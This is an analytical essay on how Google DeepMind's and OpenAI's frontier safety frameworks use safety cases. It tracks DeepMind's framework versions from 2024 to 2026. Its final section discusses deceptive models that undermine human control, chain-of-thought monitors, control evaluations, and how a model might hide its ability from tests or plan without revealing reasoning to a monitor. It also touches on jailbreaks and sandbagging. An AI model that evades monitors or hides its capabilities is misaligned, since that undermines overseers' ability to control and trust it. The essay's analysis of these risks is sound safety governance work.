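# Safety case language in Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frontier safety frameworks

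## What makes a safety case different from a list of evaluations?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies that run nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms write safety cases, and a regulator often has to approve them before granting a licence. Since 2024 the term has also appeared in AI companies' own safety rules. Google DeepMind put it into its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, while OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework calls for "Safeguards Reports" instead. Both companies already ran evaluations, which test what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold, and published the results. The new documents may mean that a release now depends on an argument that could fail, or the companies may be running and reporting the same tests under a new name.

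*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the method to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain's nuclear industry was the first to adopt it formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Before that, showing that a plant was safe mostly meant showing that it followed the design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) reports the criticism that those rules gave firms little reason to examine the safety of their own system as a whole. With a safety case, by contrast, the system counts as unsafe until its maker has argued convincingly that it is safe.

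Most writers borrow their definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), part of the ministry's online guidance, repeats the definition, which says that the argument and its evidence must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a particular system is safe for a specified use in a specified environment. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same wording.

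Hawkins illustrates the parts of a safety case with an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. "The pump" means the one in a particular design document, "routine use" means what the user's guide describes, and "adequately safe" means that the maker has reduced every hazard to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", a standard phrase in British safety regulation. The hazard log lists three dangers: blood sugar too low, blood sugar too high, and infection. The top claim therefore splits into three sub-claims, one per hazard, and each of these splits again until evidence can support it directly. The safety case also includes the reasoning that connects the levels, which is that if the log lists every credible hazard and each hazard is under control, the pump is adequately safe. A reviewer can challenge that reasoning without disputing any test result,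 for instance by naming a fourth hazard.

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s account of argument underlies the usual notations, called this joining step the warrant, meaning the reason the data bear on the claim. He also allowed for rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would be false, because such arguments make a conclusion probable but never certain. A list of evaluations contains data and may suggest a claim, but it has no warrant. Buhl and colleagues likewise distinguish a safety case, which concerns an outcome (that the risk is acceptable), from a checklist, which records that somebody carried out the steps.

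### From a test score to a claim about safety

Suppose a developer reports that its model refused 98% of harmful requests. That is a result. It supports the conclusion "deployment is acceptably safe" only with the help of further premises, and Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, spell out most of them for a hypothetical AI assistant:

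- The requests in the test are representative of what real misusers would ask.
- The safeguards in the test are no stronger than the ones in the released product.
- The testers are at least as able, well resourced and motivated as the people they stand in for.
- The model behaves in the test as it would in use, and does not put on good behaviour for the examiners.
- The model has no other path to the harm in question.
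- The developer keeps the safeguards in place, and working, for as long as the model is available.

Even with all six, a safety case still has to connect the remaining 2% to an amount of harm. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, a person who tried fifty times would get through at least once with probability 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Real attempts are not independent, and one good jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards) might get the model to comply with nearly every request in the set. The refusal rate alone is not enough to tell which of these situations applies.

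Clymer and colleagues therefore have their hypothetical developer record how long testers take to get harmful requests answered. These times go into an "uplift model". The developer first estimates the risk without the assistant, based on how long a novice would need to cause the harm and how much time novices are willing to spend. It then makes the same estimate with the assistant available, including the extra time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. The difference is the risk the assistant adds, which the developer compares with a threshold T. Some of the inputs are experts' guesses, so the final number is less certain than it looks. But a critic can see which guess to dispute, which isn't possible with a figure of 98% alone.

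### How the idea reached AI companies

In 2024, governance researchers applied safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In March, *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the arguments a developer might use into four types. In August, the UK government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, announced in *Safety cases at AISI* that it would sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that then existed. In October, Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a process in which one team at a company writes the safety case, a second team evaluates it, and senior management decides. They wanted developers to commit to deploying no future generation of systems until a safety case had passed internal review.

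The simplest of the four types is the inability argument, which claims that the model is too weak to cause the harm in any realistic setting. A red team, a group of people who play the attacker, lists ways that users or the model itself could cause a catastrophe. It then designs proxy tasks that a model would have to be able to do to carry out those plans. If the model still fails these tasks after the developer has trained it specifically to succeed, the developer concludes that it couldn't carry out the plans either. The argument is weakest where it relies on the red team's list, because people who want to misuse the model may think of something the red team missed.

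Once a model is able to cause the harm, its developer needs an argument from safeguards, which Clymer and colleagues call a control argument. The developer assumes that some users, and perhaps the model, pursue their best available strategy, and tries to show that monitoring, refusals or limits on access would stop them. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model could cause the harm but reliably will not. This is much harder to support, because conditions in use differ from conditions in testing, rare inputs can trigger behaviour that no test sampled, and a model might be behaving well only while it waits for an opportunity. The fourth type, deference, would rely on the judgment of AI advisers that had themselves proved trustworthy. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) still uses a version of this scheme, with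 a hierarchy of inability, control and alignment.

The difference between a safety case and a list of evaluations is somewhat smaller for inability arguments, which claim that a system is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments*, from November 2024, calls this the "implicit argument" behind any use of capability evaluations to show that a system is safe. On that view, a list of low scores is already part of a safety case whose premises are unstated. The template states those premises for cyberattacks. It divides the risk into combinations of attacker, method and target, and argues that only the easiest combinations need testing, because a model that cannot manage those will very probably fail at harder ones. It then matches each combination to hacking exercises. The institute acknowledges that the argument weakens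 as scores approach a danger threshold, because it then matters more whether the tests drew out the model's full ability, whether the threshold is in the right place, and whether the model underperformed on purpose. Leaving the premises unstated is therefore a much bigger problem for a strong model than for a weak one.

### The two frameworks and their thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published set of rules for detecting and responding to dangerous capabilities in its strongest models. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found twelve companies with such rules. Nine of them used capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk unless its developer added new protections.

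OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in 2023 and the second version in April 2025. The second version tracks three categories (biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement), each with two thresholds. A model with High capability significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. In biology, for example, it gives someone with basic relevant training meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools of 2021 did. A model with Critical capability opens a route to severe harm that has no ready precedent. Under the framework, OpenAI must not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk. A Critical model also needs such safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

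Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels, or CCLs. To set one, the company identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to severe harm and the minimal set of capabilities it would need to do so. Version 3.0 of its framework, which METR excerpted in 2025, has CCLs for misuse, for machine learning research and for misalignment, where the danger comes from the model's own conduct. A model reaches the first misuse level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to add to the expected harm at a severe scale. Because the definition describes a model without mitigations, a model that reaches a CCL may need safeguards, but reaching it does not determine whether the company may release the model.

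Following a framework does not amount to a safety case. A framework covers all of a company's frontier models, while a safety case covers one system in one deployment. Compliance is also just a checklist, however demanding, unless the developer can justify the framework itself. Buhl and colleagues say that a developer that has verified its own compliance must still explain why the thresholds are set where they are and why a model below them is safe enough to release.

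### Five tests

Taken together, these accounts yield five tests for any document that a company puts forward in support of a release, whatever its title.

1. It makes a stated claim about a stated deployment. "The model is safe" is too loose. The claim has to fix who gets access, under which safeguards and for how long, since offering a model through a monitored service and publishing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are very different acts.
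2. The developer fixed the level of acceptable risk in advance. Buhl and colleagues illustrate this with a chance below one in ten million per year of an event that kills a thousand people or more. Clymer and colleagues, in 2024, used a 0.1% chance of catastrophe over the deployment. For a deployment of one year the two examples lie a factor of ten thousand apart, so the choice is no formality. Early safety cases may have to make do with a level in words, but some possible result has to exceed it.
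3. Written reasoning leads from the evidence to the claim. Even specialists slip here. Feakins and colleagues point to the AI Security Institute's cyber template, where evidence sits directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.
4. Someone other than the author has challenged the argument. In the process that Buhl, Hilton and colleagues, in *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, set out for the institute in February 2025, a red team and then a decision-maker can each reject the case and send it back to its writer. The reviewers need expertise, time and access to the model for this to mean much.
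5. A decision changes if the case fails. The hypothetical developer of the misuse example has a policy to this effect: it does not deploy an assistant whose estimated risk exceeds T.

A document can meet some of these criteria without meeting all of them. A company that refused to release any model scoring above a set mark on a biology exam would have a go/no-go rule but no argument to support it. Another company might write a careful argument that the people deciding on the release never read.

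### What checklists do well, and how safety cases go wrong

The biology exam rule would have its merits. Buhl and colleagues concede that specific rules are usually public, short and clear-cut, so outsiders can check whether a company has followed them and regulators can enforce them consistently. Rules are often cheaper to comply with as well. But in a fast-moving field they can lock in outdated practices, and a developer has little reason to do more than they require. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a longstanding critic of safety cases, wrote in a mailing-list thread titled *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits* (Leveson, 2014) that a firm that must follow a specific process cannot select which information the regulator sees, which prevents confirmation bias. This is a little too strong, since someone still has to choose the tests and interpret the scores, but an author whose task is to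 argue for safety has far more room to leave things out.

The loss of an RAF Nimrod shows how badly that can end. In September 2006 the reconnaissance aircraft caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the judge who led the inquiry, recalls that the military had outsourced the aircraft's safety case to its original manufacturers and that nobody at the Nimrods' home base had helped to write it. The parties signed it off during a PowerPoint session, although 40 per cent of the risks in it, including the fatal one, still lacked proper mitigation. Haddon-Cave called this "paper safety" and found it across military safety cases, which were written to argue that equipment was safe when they should have been used to find what might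 make it unsafe. He still called safety cases "invaluable", and his inquiry concluded, in a passage Hawkins quotes, that a properly prepared one would have saved the aircraft.

The form of a safety case can hide gaps in its argument. Haddon-Cave had seen argument diagrams yards long, and he passed on a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at York, that such diagrams give both their makers and their readers unearned confidence. One box may assert that the developer has acceptably mitigated all identified hazards, but refer the reader to a log that records a much messier situation.

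Confirmation bias is a more basic problem, because the author starts with the conclusion. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research which found that producing a safety case without it is extremely difficult or even impossible. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who are sympathetic to the method, dismissed some of the standard objections but considered this one credible. Sujan et al. (2016) relay a finding that evidence for safety cases' value to regulators was lacking, and a charge that poor ones encouraged a "tick-box" attitude. A safety case can thus become the kind of checklist it was supposed to improve on.

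All of this applies to AI developers too. The essay *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases?* records an objection from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects that writing safety cases would damage researchers' judgement by making them argue that a model is safe. Clymer and colleagues had proposed a remedy in 2024, a "risk case" which argues that the AI system is unsafe, so that both sides are heard as in a trial. Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of this remedy. They note that authorities such as the Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of the idea meant it to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a written case against release would be useless to an AI company's board.

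Their own main criticism is that an aircraft engine is made safe by engineers' decisions throughout its development, with testing as one step among many, whereas the AI literature mostly tries to justify a finished model at release on the ground that the developer looked for problems and found none. Such a safety case is close to a list of evaluations with a conclusion attached. This may be partly because the methods for anything better do not exist yet. Buhl and colleagues at the AI Security Institute, who favour safety cases, acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could yet write a complete and correct one for a frontier system. Gaps in a company's reasoning may therefore reflect the limits of the science, so it is fairer to check whether the company wrote its reasoning down and let someone else look for gaps.

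## How did Google DeepMind's deployment rules use safety cases from 2024 to 2026?

Google DeepMind has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, and the safety case has a different role in each. In May 2024 it was one option among several. In February 2025 the company began requiring an approved safety case before the general release of any model that had crossed a misuse threshold. That September it extended the requirement to smaller releases and some internal use. In April 2026 the safety case became a supplement to another document, the residual risk assessment.

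### Version 1.0: one option among four

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 May 2024, set seven CCLs in four areas: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D), which here means a model's ability to speed up the building of other AI models. A separate table described four levels of protection for a deployed model:

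- Level 0 was the status quo, with safety training and filters against general misuse.
- Level 1 added safeguards against the particular dangerous capability, and periodic red-teaming.
- Level 2 had the title "Safety case with red team validation".
- Level 3 meant preventing all access to the capability, which the company called an open research problem.

At Level 2, the developers would first write a safety case that considered the capability and the deployment setting, and use it to set a robustness target for the safeguards that would keep the number of incidents below a limit fixed in advance. They would then build much the same safeguards as at Level 1, and release the model only after showing that these met the target. For example, if the company expected 1,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a biological weapon and would tolerate two successes, the safeguards would have to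 stop 99.8% of attempts. (These numbers are made up, since the company gave none.) The company would not release the model if a red team got through once in every fifty tries.

A safety case normally draws on existing evidence, but this one came first and determined how good the evidence had to be. It had one advantage over everything the company has written since, because someone had to set the acceptable number of incidents before testing began.

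But the company did not have to use Level 2. It described the levels as illustrative and left matching them to CCLs for later. Readers of the framework could not have predicted whether a model that could help an amateur make a known biological weapon would receive the protections of Level 1, 2 or 3.

Stein-Perlman (2024), in *DeepMind’s “Frontier Safety Framework” is weak and unambitious*, pointed out that the framework often used the word "aim" but never "commit", and that no test result triggered any particular safeguard. He thought it was too imprecise for the company to commit to. Mowshowitz (2024), in *On DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework*, welcomed DeepMind's publishing a framework at all, since critics can only improve a plan they can read, but he agreed that this one was weak. He wrote that it had mitigation levels but "no mitigation plans".

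Mowshowitz did credit the company, too generously, with a promise to halt development and deployment if a model reached a CCL before the safeguards were ready. Google DeepMind had written that it "would put on hold" further deployment or development "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests, so it had not committed to a halt. Both options were meant to keep a model with a critical capability from being deployed without appropriate safeguards.

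Google DeepMind staff replied in the comments under Stein-Perlman's post that "deployment" meant external deployment unless the text stated otherwise. They said they preferred to try the framework out for a while before making commitments, because the science was at an early stage, and that the company was already running dangerous-capability tests without any official commitment to do so. This is a fair defence of a first draft, since a company that binds itself to an untested procedure may soon have to break its word. The framework also set a target of early 2025 for putting it into practice.

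### Version 2.0: a safety case for every misuse threshold

The second version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 4 February 2025, replaced the four deployment levels with a single three-step procedure for every misuse CCL. According to a footnote, this procedure comes from the old Level 2. Google DeepMind explained in a blog post the same day, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), that it had come to believe all critical capabilities "warrant this thorough mitigation process".

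1. The company develops safeguards and a safety case together, testing the safeguards and revising both.
2. A corporate governance body reviews the safety case. General release happens only after that body has judged the case adequate for each CCL the model has reached.
3. After release, the company updates the safety case through red-teaming and revised threat models, which are accounts of who might cause harm and how.

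This answered the main complaint about version 1.0 by attaching a definite consequence to crossing a threshold. On paper, a model that crossed one now needed a go/no-go argument, which someone other than its writers had to accept before general release.

The procedure was also vaguer than Level 2 had been. It dropped the robustness target and the fixed number of incidents, leaving "adequate" as the only standard. It also dropped validation by a red team before release. It mentioned red-teaming only after release and called the tests before release "assurance evaluations". Those may well have included red-teaming, but the company no longer promised it.

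The rule applied only to general availability, which meant public deployment for production use without significant restrictions on users or uses, so the company could offer a model to selected customers before anyone had approved its safety case. Google DeepMind also wrote that its adoption of the protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations in the field adopted similar ones. Stein-Perlman's complaint about commitments therefore still had some force, although the company now described what it would do instead of mostly what it might do.

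#### The company's definition of a safety case

Version 2.0 was the first to define a safety case, describing it in a footnote as an "assessable argument" showing how the severe risks associated with a model's CCLs "have been minimised to an appropriate level". Unlike the Ministry of Defence definition that Google DeepMind researchers used in their AGI safety paper the same year, it doesn't mention evidence or a specified use and environment. It also covers only the risks linked to the CCLs, so a safety case could be complete without addressing other ways the model might do harm.

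The phrase "showing how" is also a problem because it presupposes that the company has reduced the risk and only needs to explain how. Haddon-Cave found a similar attitude in the Nimrod safety case. However, "assessable" means that a reviewer must be able to check the argument. The footnote also refers readers to the AI Security Institute's inability template, which suggests that the company had something more rigorous in mind than its one-sentence definition.

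The wording changed slightly in each later version. In September 2025 "minimised" became "reduced", and in April 2026 "an appropriate level" became "an acceptable level". Minimising a risk usually means lowering it as far as is practicable, as British safety law expects, whereas a company that only has to reduce it to an acceptable level can stop once it gets there. I would not read much into these changes, because "minimised to an appropriate level" was already a muddled phrase and the February 2025 blog post already used "acceptable". More importantly, no version gives a figure or description that separates acceptable from unacceptable risk.

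### Version 3.0: AI research and internal use

Version 2.0 treated ML R&D as a misuse risk, in which someone might steal or misuse a model that could accelerate AI research and build other powerful models with it. Google DeepMind therefore needed an approved safety case to release such a model generally, but not to use it internally, where the model would presumably do most of its research.

The third version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published on 22 September 2025, addressed this gap and gave ML R&D its own chapter. A safety case for a model at an ML R&D CCL now had to pass review before any external or "large scale" internal deployment. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain that a model this capable might act in ways nobody had directed, and that the company would probably build it into its development and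 deployment of further AI. However, the framework gives no measure of "large scale" and requires no safety case for further development of the model.

The rule for misuse now covered all external deployments, including the limited releases it had previously left out. The company also dropped the clause that made its adoption of the protocols depend on its competitors.

Google DeepMind listed for the first time what a misuse safety case "could take into account":

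- how far the safeguards have reduced the risk
- how likely misuse is and what it would lead to, including the chance that the model improves after the assessment or that someone gets around the safeguards
- the scale of the deployment, since a small private release may carry much less risk than a public one
- the capabilities and safeguards of other companies' public models
- how often related events have happened, and how severe they were

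For ML R&D, the list leaves out the comparison with other companies' models and adds the model's propensity to misbehave. These factors are sensible to consider, but listing them does not amount to making an argument.

In the company's example of the first factor, tests might suggest that the model's refusal rate and resistance to jailbreaks together make the risk substantially lower than it would be without safeguards. Almost any working safeguard would meet that standard. If a model would help 100 attackers a year without safeguards and 30 with them, the risk is substantially lower even though the model still helps 30 attackers a year.

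Some of the other changes in version 3.0 loosened the rules:

- Under version 2.0 the safety case "will be updated" after release. It now "may be updated", if monitoring shows a need.
- Version 2.0 had named three councils as examples of bodies that would approve the response when a model reached a warning level: the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. These names disappeared, and the "appropriate corporate governance body" that reviewed safety cases became an "appropriate governance function". A journalist or regulator can ask whether the AGI Safety Council met. It is harder to ask that about a function.
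- The sentence about putting deployment or development on hold, which the company had already softened in version 2.0 from "would" to "may involve", disappeared as well.

The thresholds that determine when the company owes a safety case also became less exact. In version 1.0, one sign that a model had reached the first ML R&D threshold was that it could triple the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the example was a doubling of AI progress compared with 2020–2024. Since version 3.0, the model must have caused AI progress to accelerate "substantially" from "historical rates", and no number is given. The first cyber uplift threshold had likewise included a cost reduction of an order of magnitude or more, which was replaced by "sufficient uplift" for additional expected harm at severe scale. Flynn and colleagues describe the new definitions as sharper because they concentrate on threats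 that warrant the strictest treatment. The definitions may be sharper about the kind of harm, but they make it harder for anyone outside the company to tell whether a model has reached a threshold.

### Version 3.1: the residual risk assessment

The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, dated 17 April 2026, divides risk management into five stages. The company identifies risks, assesses how dangerous the model would be without safeguards (the "inherent" risk), applies safeguards, assesses the remaining ("residual") risk, and decides whether to accept it. The framework also adds Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which sit below the CCLs and mark "significant but not severe" harm. One TCL covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other covers a model's ability to evade oversight.

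In version 3.0, the assessment of safeguards "takes the form of a safety case". In version 3.1, the company instead writes a residual risk assessment, which covers nearly the same list of factors. Version 3.1 also adds that a safety case will supplement this assessment where the model has reached a CCL.

Versions 2.0 and 3.0 required reviewers to find the safety case adequate, whereas version 3.1 requires them to find the residual risk acceptable, "including a safety case where a CCL has been reached". A reviewer might think that a model is safe enough but that the argument for its safety is poor. In September 2025 that reviewer would have had to send the argument back, but the wording in place since April 2026 leaves room for approving the release anyway.

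A more charitable reading is that Google DeepMind wanted to start reviewing models at a lower level of danger, where a full safety case for each would have been disproportionate. On this reading, it created a lighter assessment for all of them and kept the safety case for the most dangerous, so a model at a CCL gets everything it got before plus another assessment. The glossary gives this some support, since it still defines a safety case as an assessable argument and says that safety cases "inform" the decision to accept a risk. But it bases the safety case on the same considerations as the residual risk assessment and never explains what the safety case should add, so a team could satisfy the text by using the same document for both.

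The company's change log lists six changes and omits this one, unless it falls under "more detail on our risk management process". Outside accounts mostly followed the log. Rijo (2026) covers the same six items in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* and calls three of them editorial.

Version 3.1 loosened some rules but tightened others. Under version 3.0, the company would accept the risk of a model at a CCL "if, for example" it met certain conditions, which left other routes to acceptance open. Version 3.1 removed the words "for example". The company also replaced its weak illustration about refusal rates. The results should now suggest that attackers "are unlikely to be able to circumvent safeguards", which describes the protected model itself rather than comparing it with an unprotected one.

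Internal use of a model at an ML R&D CCL now needs approval when the use is "high-risk", rather than when it is "large scale". The glossary's two examples of high-risk use are building internal security infrastructure and automating ML R&D. This seems the better criterion, because ten engineers who let a model rewrite the company's security systems could do more damage than ten thousand who use it to draft emails.

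Two smaller edits in version 3.1 have the opposite effect. Google DeepMind dropped the word "reliably" from its statement that its process let it "reliably prevent" the deployment of models with unacceptable risk. It also changed when an updated model needs a new assessment. Under version 3.0, a material increase in performance was enough. Under version 3.1, the company must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier justification for accepting the risk.

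Version 3.1 was still the newest edition when Rijo wrote in late September 2026, and it is the last in Google DeepMind's list of versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has separate sections for CCL and TCL assessments, so the company was still using the April terms.

### Three models under four sets of rules

Three hypothetical models illustrate these changes. The first is below every threshold. The second has reached the TCL for chemical and biological weapons but not the CCL. The third has reached a misuse CCL, and the company wants to give it only to a few trusted testers outside Google.

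| Version | Below every threshold | At the chemical and biological TCL | At a misuse CCL, trusted testers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Extra safeguards; a safety case only if the company chooses Level 2 |
| 2.0 (February 2025) | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | A safety case in preparation, but no approval needed before this release |
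| 3.0 (September 2025) | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | A safety case that reviewers have found adequate |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Ordinary safeguards | A residual risk that reviewers have found acceptable | A residual risk that reviewers have found acceptable, with a safety case |

Google DeepMind's rules for models below every threshold barely changed. Since version 3.0 of its framework, the company has justified accepting the risk from these models with a one-sentence inability argument: they should not have the capabilities they would need to contribute substantially to severe harm.

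Version 3.1 changed the rules most for models at the TCL. Before April 2026, such a model would have received special attention only if it had also come close enough to the CCL to set off a warning. Google DeepMind must now assess the model's safeguards and get approval before releasing it externally, but it does not need a safety case.

Version 3.0 had the strictest rules for trusted-tester releases. A footnote in version 3.1 adds an exception for low-risk external deployments such as these. Google DeepMind may skip the full capability assessment if reviewers find that the residual risk would be acceptable "even if" the model had reached a threshold. For a CCL, this finding includes a safety case. The sensible way to apply the exception is to assume that the model has reached the threshold and argue that such a small release would still be safe. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access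 to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes one limited release, reporting that Google at first withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public.

The distinction between the last two columns now depends on the difference between "significant" and "severe" harm. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a team member at the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that the company never explains how the two terms differ. The commentary treats this as a gap in the definitions, but it also has a practical consequence, because the company must write a safety case only when the harm is severe. If a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that kills fifty people, nobody outside Google can tell from the framework which document the company has to write.

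The same commentary is favourable overall. Its author welcomes the TCLs because they bring risks under management before they become severe, and finds the five stages easier to follow than the old text. The author criticises the framework's accountability because it doesn't specify when outside experts take part or what they get to see, and because the new governance section has too little detail to show who can block a deployment.

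### Did regulation change the vocabulary?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and California's SB 53 may have influenced the later versions. The Code describes how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, and SB 53 is a 2025 law that requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks. Google DeepMind does not attribute its wording to either, so this is an inference from the texts.

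Signs of European influence first appear in version 3.0. Versions 1.0 and 2.0 provided for outside involvement "where appropriate", which version 3.0 changed to "where required or appropriate". It also introduced "post-market monitoring", a term used in European product law, and in one place "systemic risk", the AI Act's term, although it referred to "severe" risk nearly everywhere else. Its risk assessment now ran from identification through analysis to acceptance. METR (2025) had published a model framework with the same sequence that August, based mainly on the EU Code. The shared sequence may reflect European influence, but the company could also have taken it from general risk management, which uses similar stages.

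The evidence that SB 53 influenced the framework is weaker. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind lists Anthropic's compliance framework for the law among the documents that informed its own. It also added "unauthorized modification" of model weights to the dangers its security measures address; earlier versions mentioned only theft and leaks. According to the *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* commentary, Anthropic and OpenAI have published separate documents to meet their obligations under SB 53 and the EU rules, while Google DeepMind apparently has not. If its one framework also has to meet those obligations, the company has a reason to avoid promises it might fail to keep, which could explain why it dropped a word like "reliably".

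The TCLs, however, are a more likely cause of the safety case's reduced role than regulation. Once the company had decided to review models below the CCLs, it needed a lighter document than a safety case, and it then based its decisions about the more dangerous models on that document too. Regulation is a poor explanation because Version 3.0 already contained most of the European vocabulary, and the safety case was still the document that reviewers had to approve.

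## How did Google DeepMind plan to argue that a deceptive model would be safe?

Google DeepMind's misuse rules cover people who might use a model to cause harm. In version 2.0 of its framework, the company also considered a model that works against its own developer, and outlined two safety cases for deploying one. The first was that the model was too weak to do serious damage, and the second was that a monitor reading its reasoning would catch it. Google DeepMind removed this outline in September 2025. Since April 2026 it has had firmer rules for such models, but they call for a safety case only if the model has also reached a Critical Capability Level (CCL).

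Google DeepMind used "deceptive alignment" to mean the risk that AI systems "purposefully undermine human control". Other researchers often use the term more narrowly, for a model that behaves well in training because it is waiting for a chance to pursue some other goal. The company gave no opinion on how likely this risk was, and described the section as exploratory. The section also replaced the CCL for autonomy in Version 1.0, and the company explained in a footnote that the new section covered most of the advanced risk.

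### The two Instrumental Reasoning levels

Instrumental reasoning means working out which steps would serve a goal. Any model that can plan a software project does some of it. Google DeepMind was concerned about what a model could do by combining this reasoning with situational awareness and stealth. Situational awareness is the ability to work out and use relevant details of the setting in which the model is running. Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight.

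A model reaches Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 when it has enough situational awareness and stealth that, without further safeguards, Google DeepMind "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. It reaches Level 2 when the company cannot rule this out even while monitoring the model's relevant outputs, including the scratchpads where it writes working notes.

The words "cannot rule out" put the burden of proof on the company, so a model counts as having reached the level if the tests are inconclusive. Safety cases are supposed to work this way. The misuse thresholds of the time were less demanding, because a model crossed one only if it could actually give an attacker significant help.

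Unlike the other CCLs, which describe what a model can do without mitigations, Level 2 also depends on how good the monitor is. A better monitor could bring the same model back below Level 2. A model could also reach Level 2 without becoming more capable overall, if its reasoning became harder to read.

For Level 1, the company proposed an automated monitor that would read the model's chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. The monitor would run in high-stakes deployments where the model posed a significant risk of undermining human control. For Level 2, the company listed the mitigation as "Future work".

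### The two safety cases

Google DeepMind wrote that a developer's safety case should show that the risk is low enough for deployment "even if the model were trying to meaningfully undermine human control". Under this assumption, the developer does not have to determine whether a well-behaved model is trustworthy or is waiting for a chance to misbehave, which testing may never settle.

The risk is roughly the chance that the model tries to undermine control multiplied by the chance that it succeeds if it tries. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind in effect assumed that the model would try, so the safety argument had to show that it was unlikely to succeed. The framework offered two ways to do this.

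The first is an inability argument. Written out in full, it runs:

1. A model cannot substantially undermine human control without the situational awareness and stealth that define Level 1.
2. If the model had those abilities, the company's tests would reveal them.
3. The model falls short in the tests.
4. Therefore the model could not substantially undermine human control, even if it tried.

Test scores support only the claim that the model fell short on the abilities tested. Google DeepMind also needs threat modelling to show that these are the right abilities to test, and evidence that testers tried hard to draw out the model's full ability before it can trust a low score. Under version 2.0, testers would make some of that effort by trying to equip the model with suitable tools and other enhancements. Later versions refer readers to a 2025 paper on evaluations of stealth and situational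 awareness, and those evaluations would supply the scores.

Like any inability argument, this one weakens as a model nears the threshold. The problem is worse than usual here, because a model with the situational awareness and stealth that the test is meant to measure could use them to recognise the test and hide its ability.

The second safety case is that automated monitoring is adequate to catch the model's malicious behaviour, and that a "control evaluation" has validated the monitoring. This evaluation is a red-team exercise that tests the safeguards on the assumption that the model is working against them. Google DeepMind named only the monitor and this exercise. The table lists what else must be true for the conclusion to follow.

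| Premise | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model has to write out its reasoning to plan anything seriously harmful | Tests of what it can do without writing, and of whether its written reasoning matches how it reaches its answers |
| The monitor recognises harmful reasoning when it appears | The control evaluation |
| The attempts in the control evaluation are at least as hard to catch as the model's own would be | A comparison of the red team's skill and effort with the model's abilities |
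| The monitor covers every deployment where a missed attempt could be serious | Records of where the model runs and with what access |
| People or automatic controls respond to an alarm in time | Drills and records of past incidents |
| **Conclusion:** the model is unlikely to undermine human control, even if it tries | |

The argument depends mostly on the premise that the model cannot work out a harmful plan without writing down something revealing. If a plan takes five steps and the monitor has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, the chance that all five get past it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. But if the model can work out the whole plan without writing down anything revealing, the monitor is likely to miss all five steps for the same reason, and the probabilities can no longer be multiplied. A control evaluation would not expose this problem if the red team's attempts all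 came with readable reasoning.

A developer needs only one of the two safety cases. It can use the first for a weak model but needs the second for a stronger one. Google DeepMind wrote that when neither case can show that a model is safe, the model "is deemed to have reached the second CCL", or Level 2.

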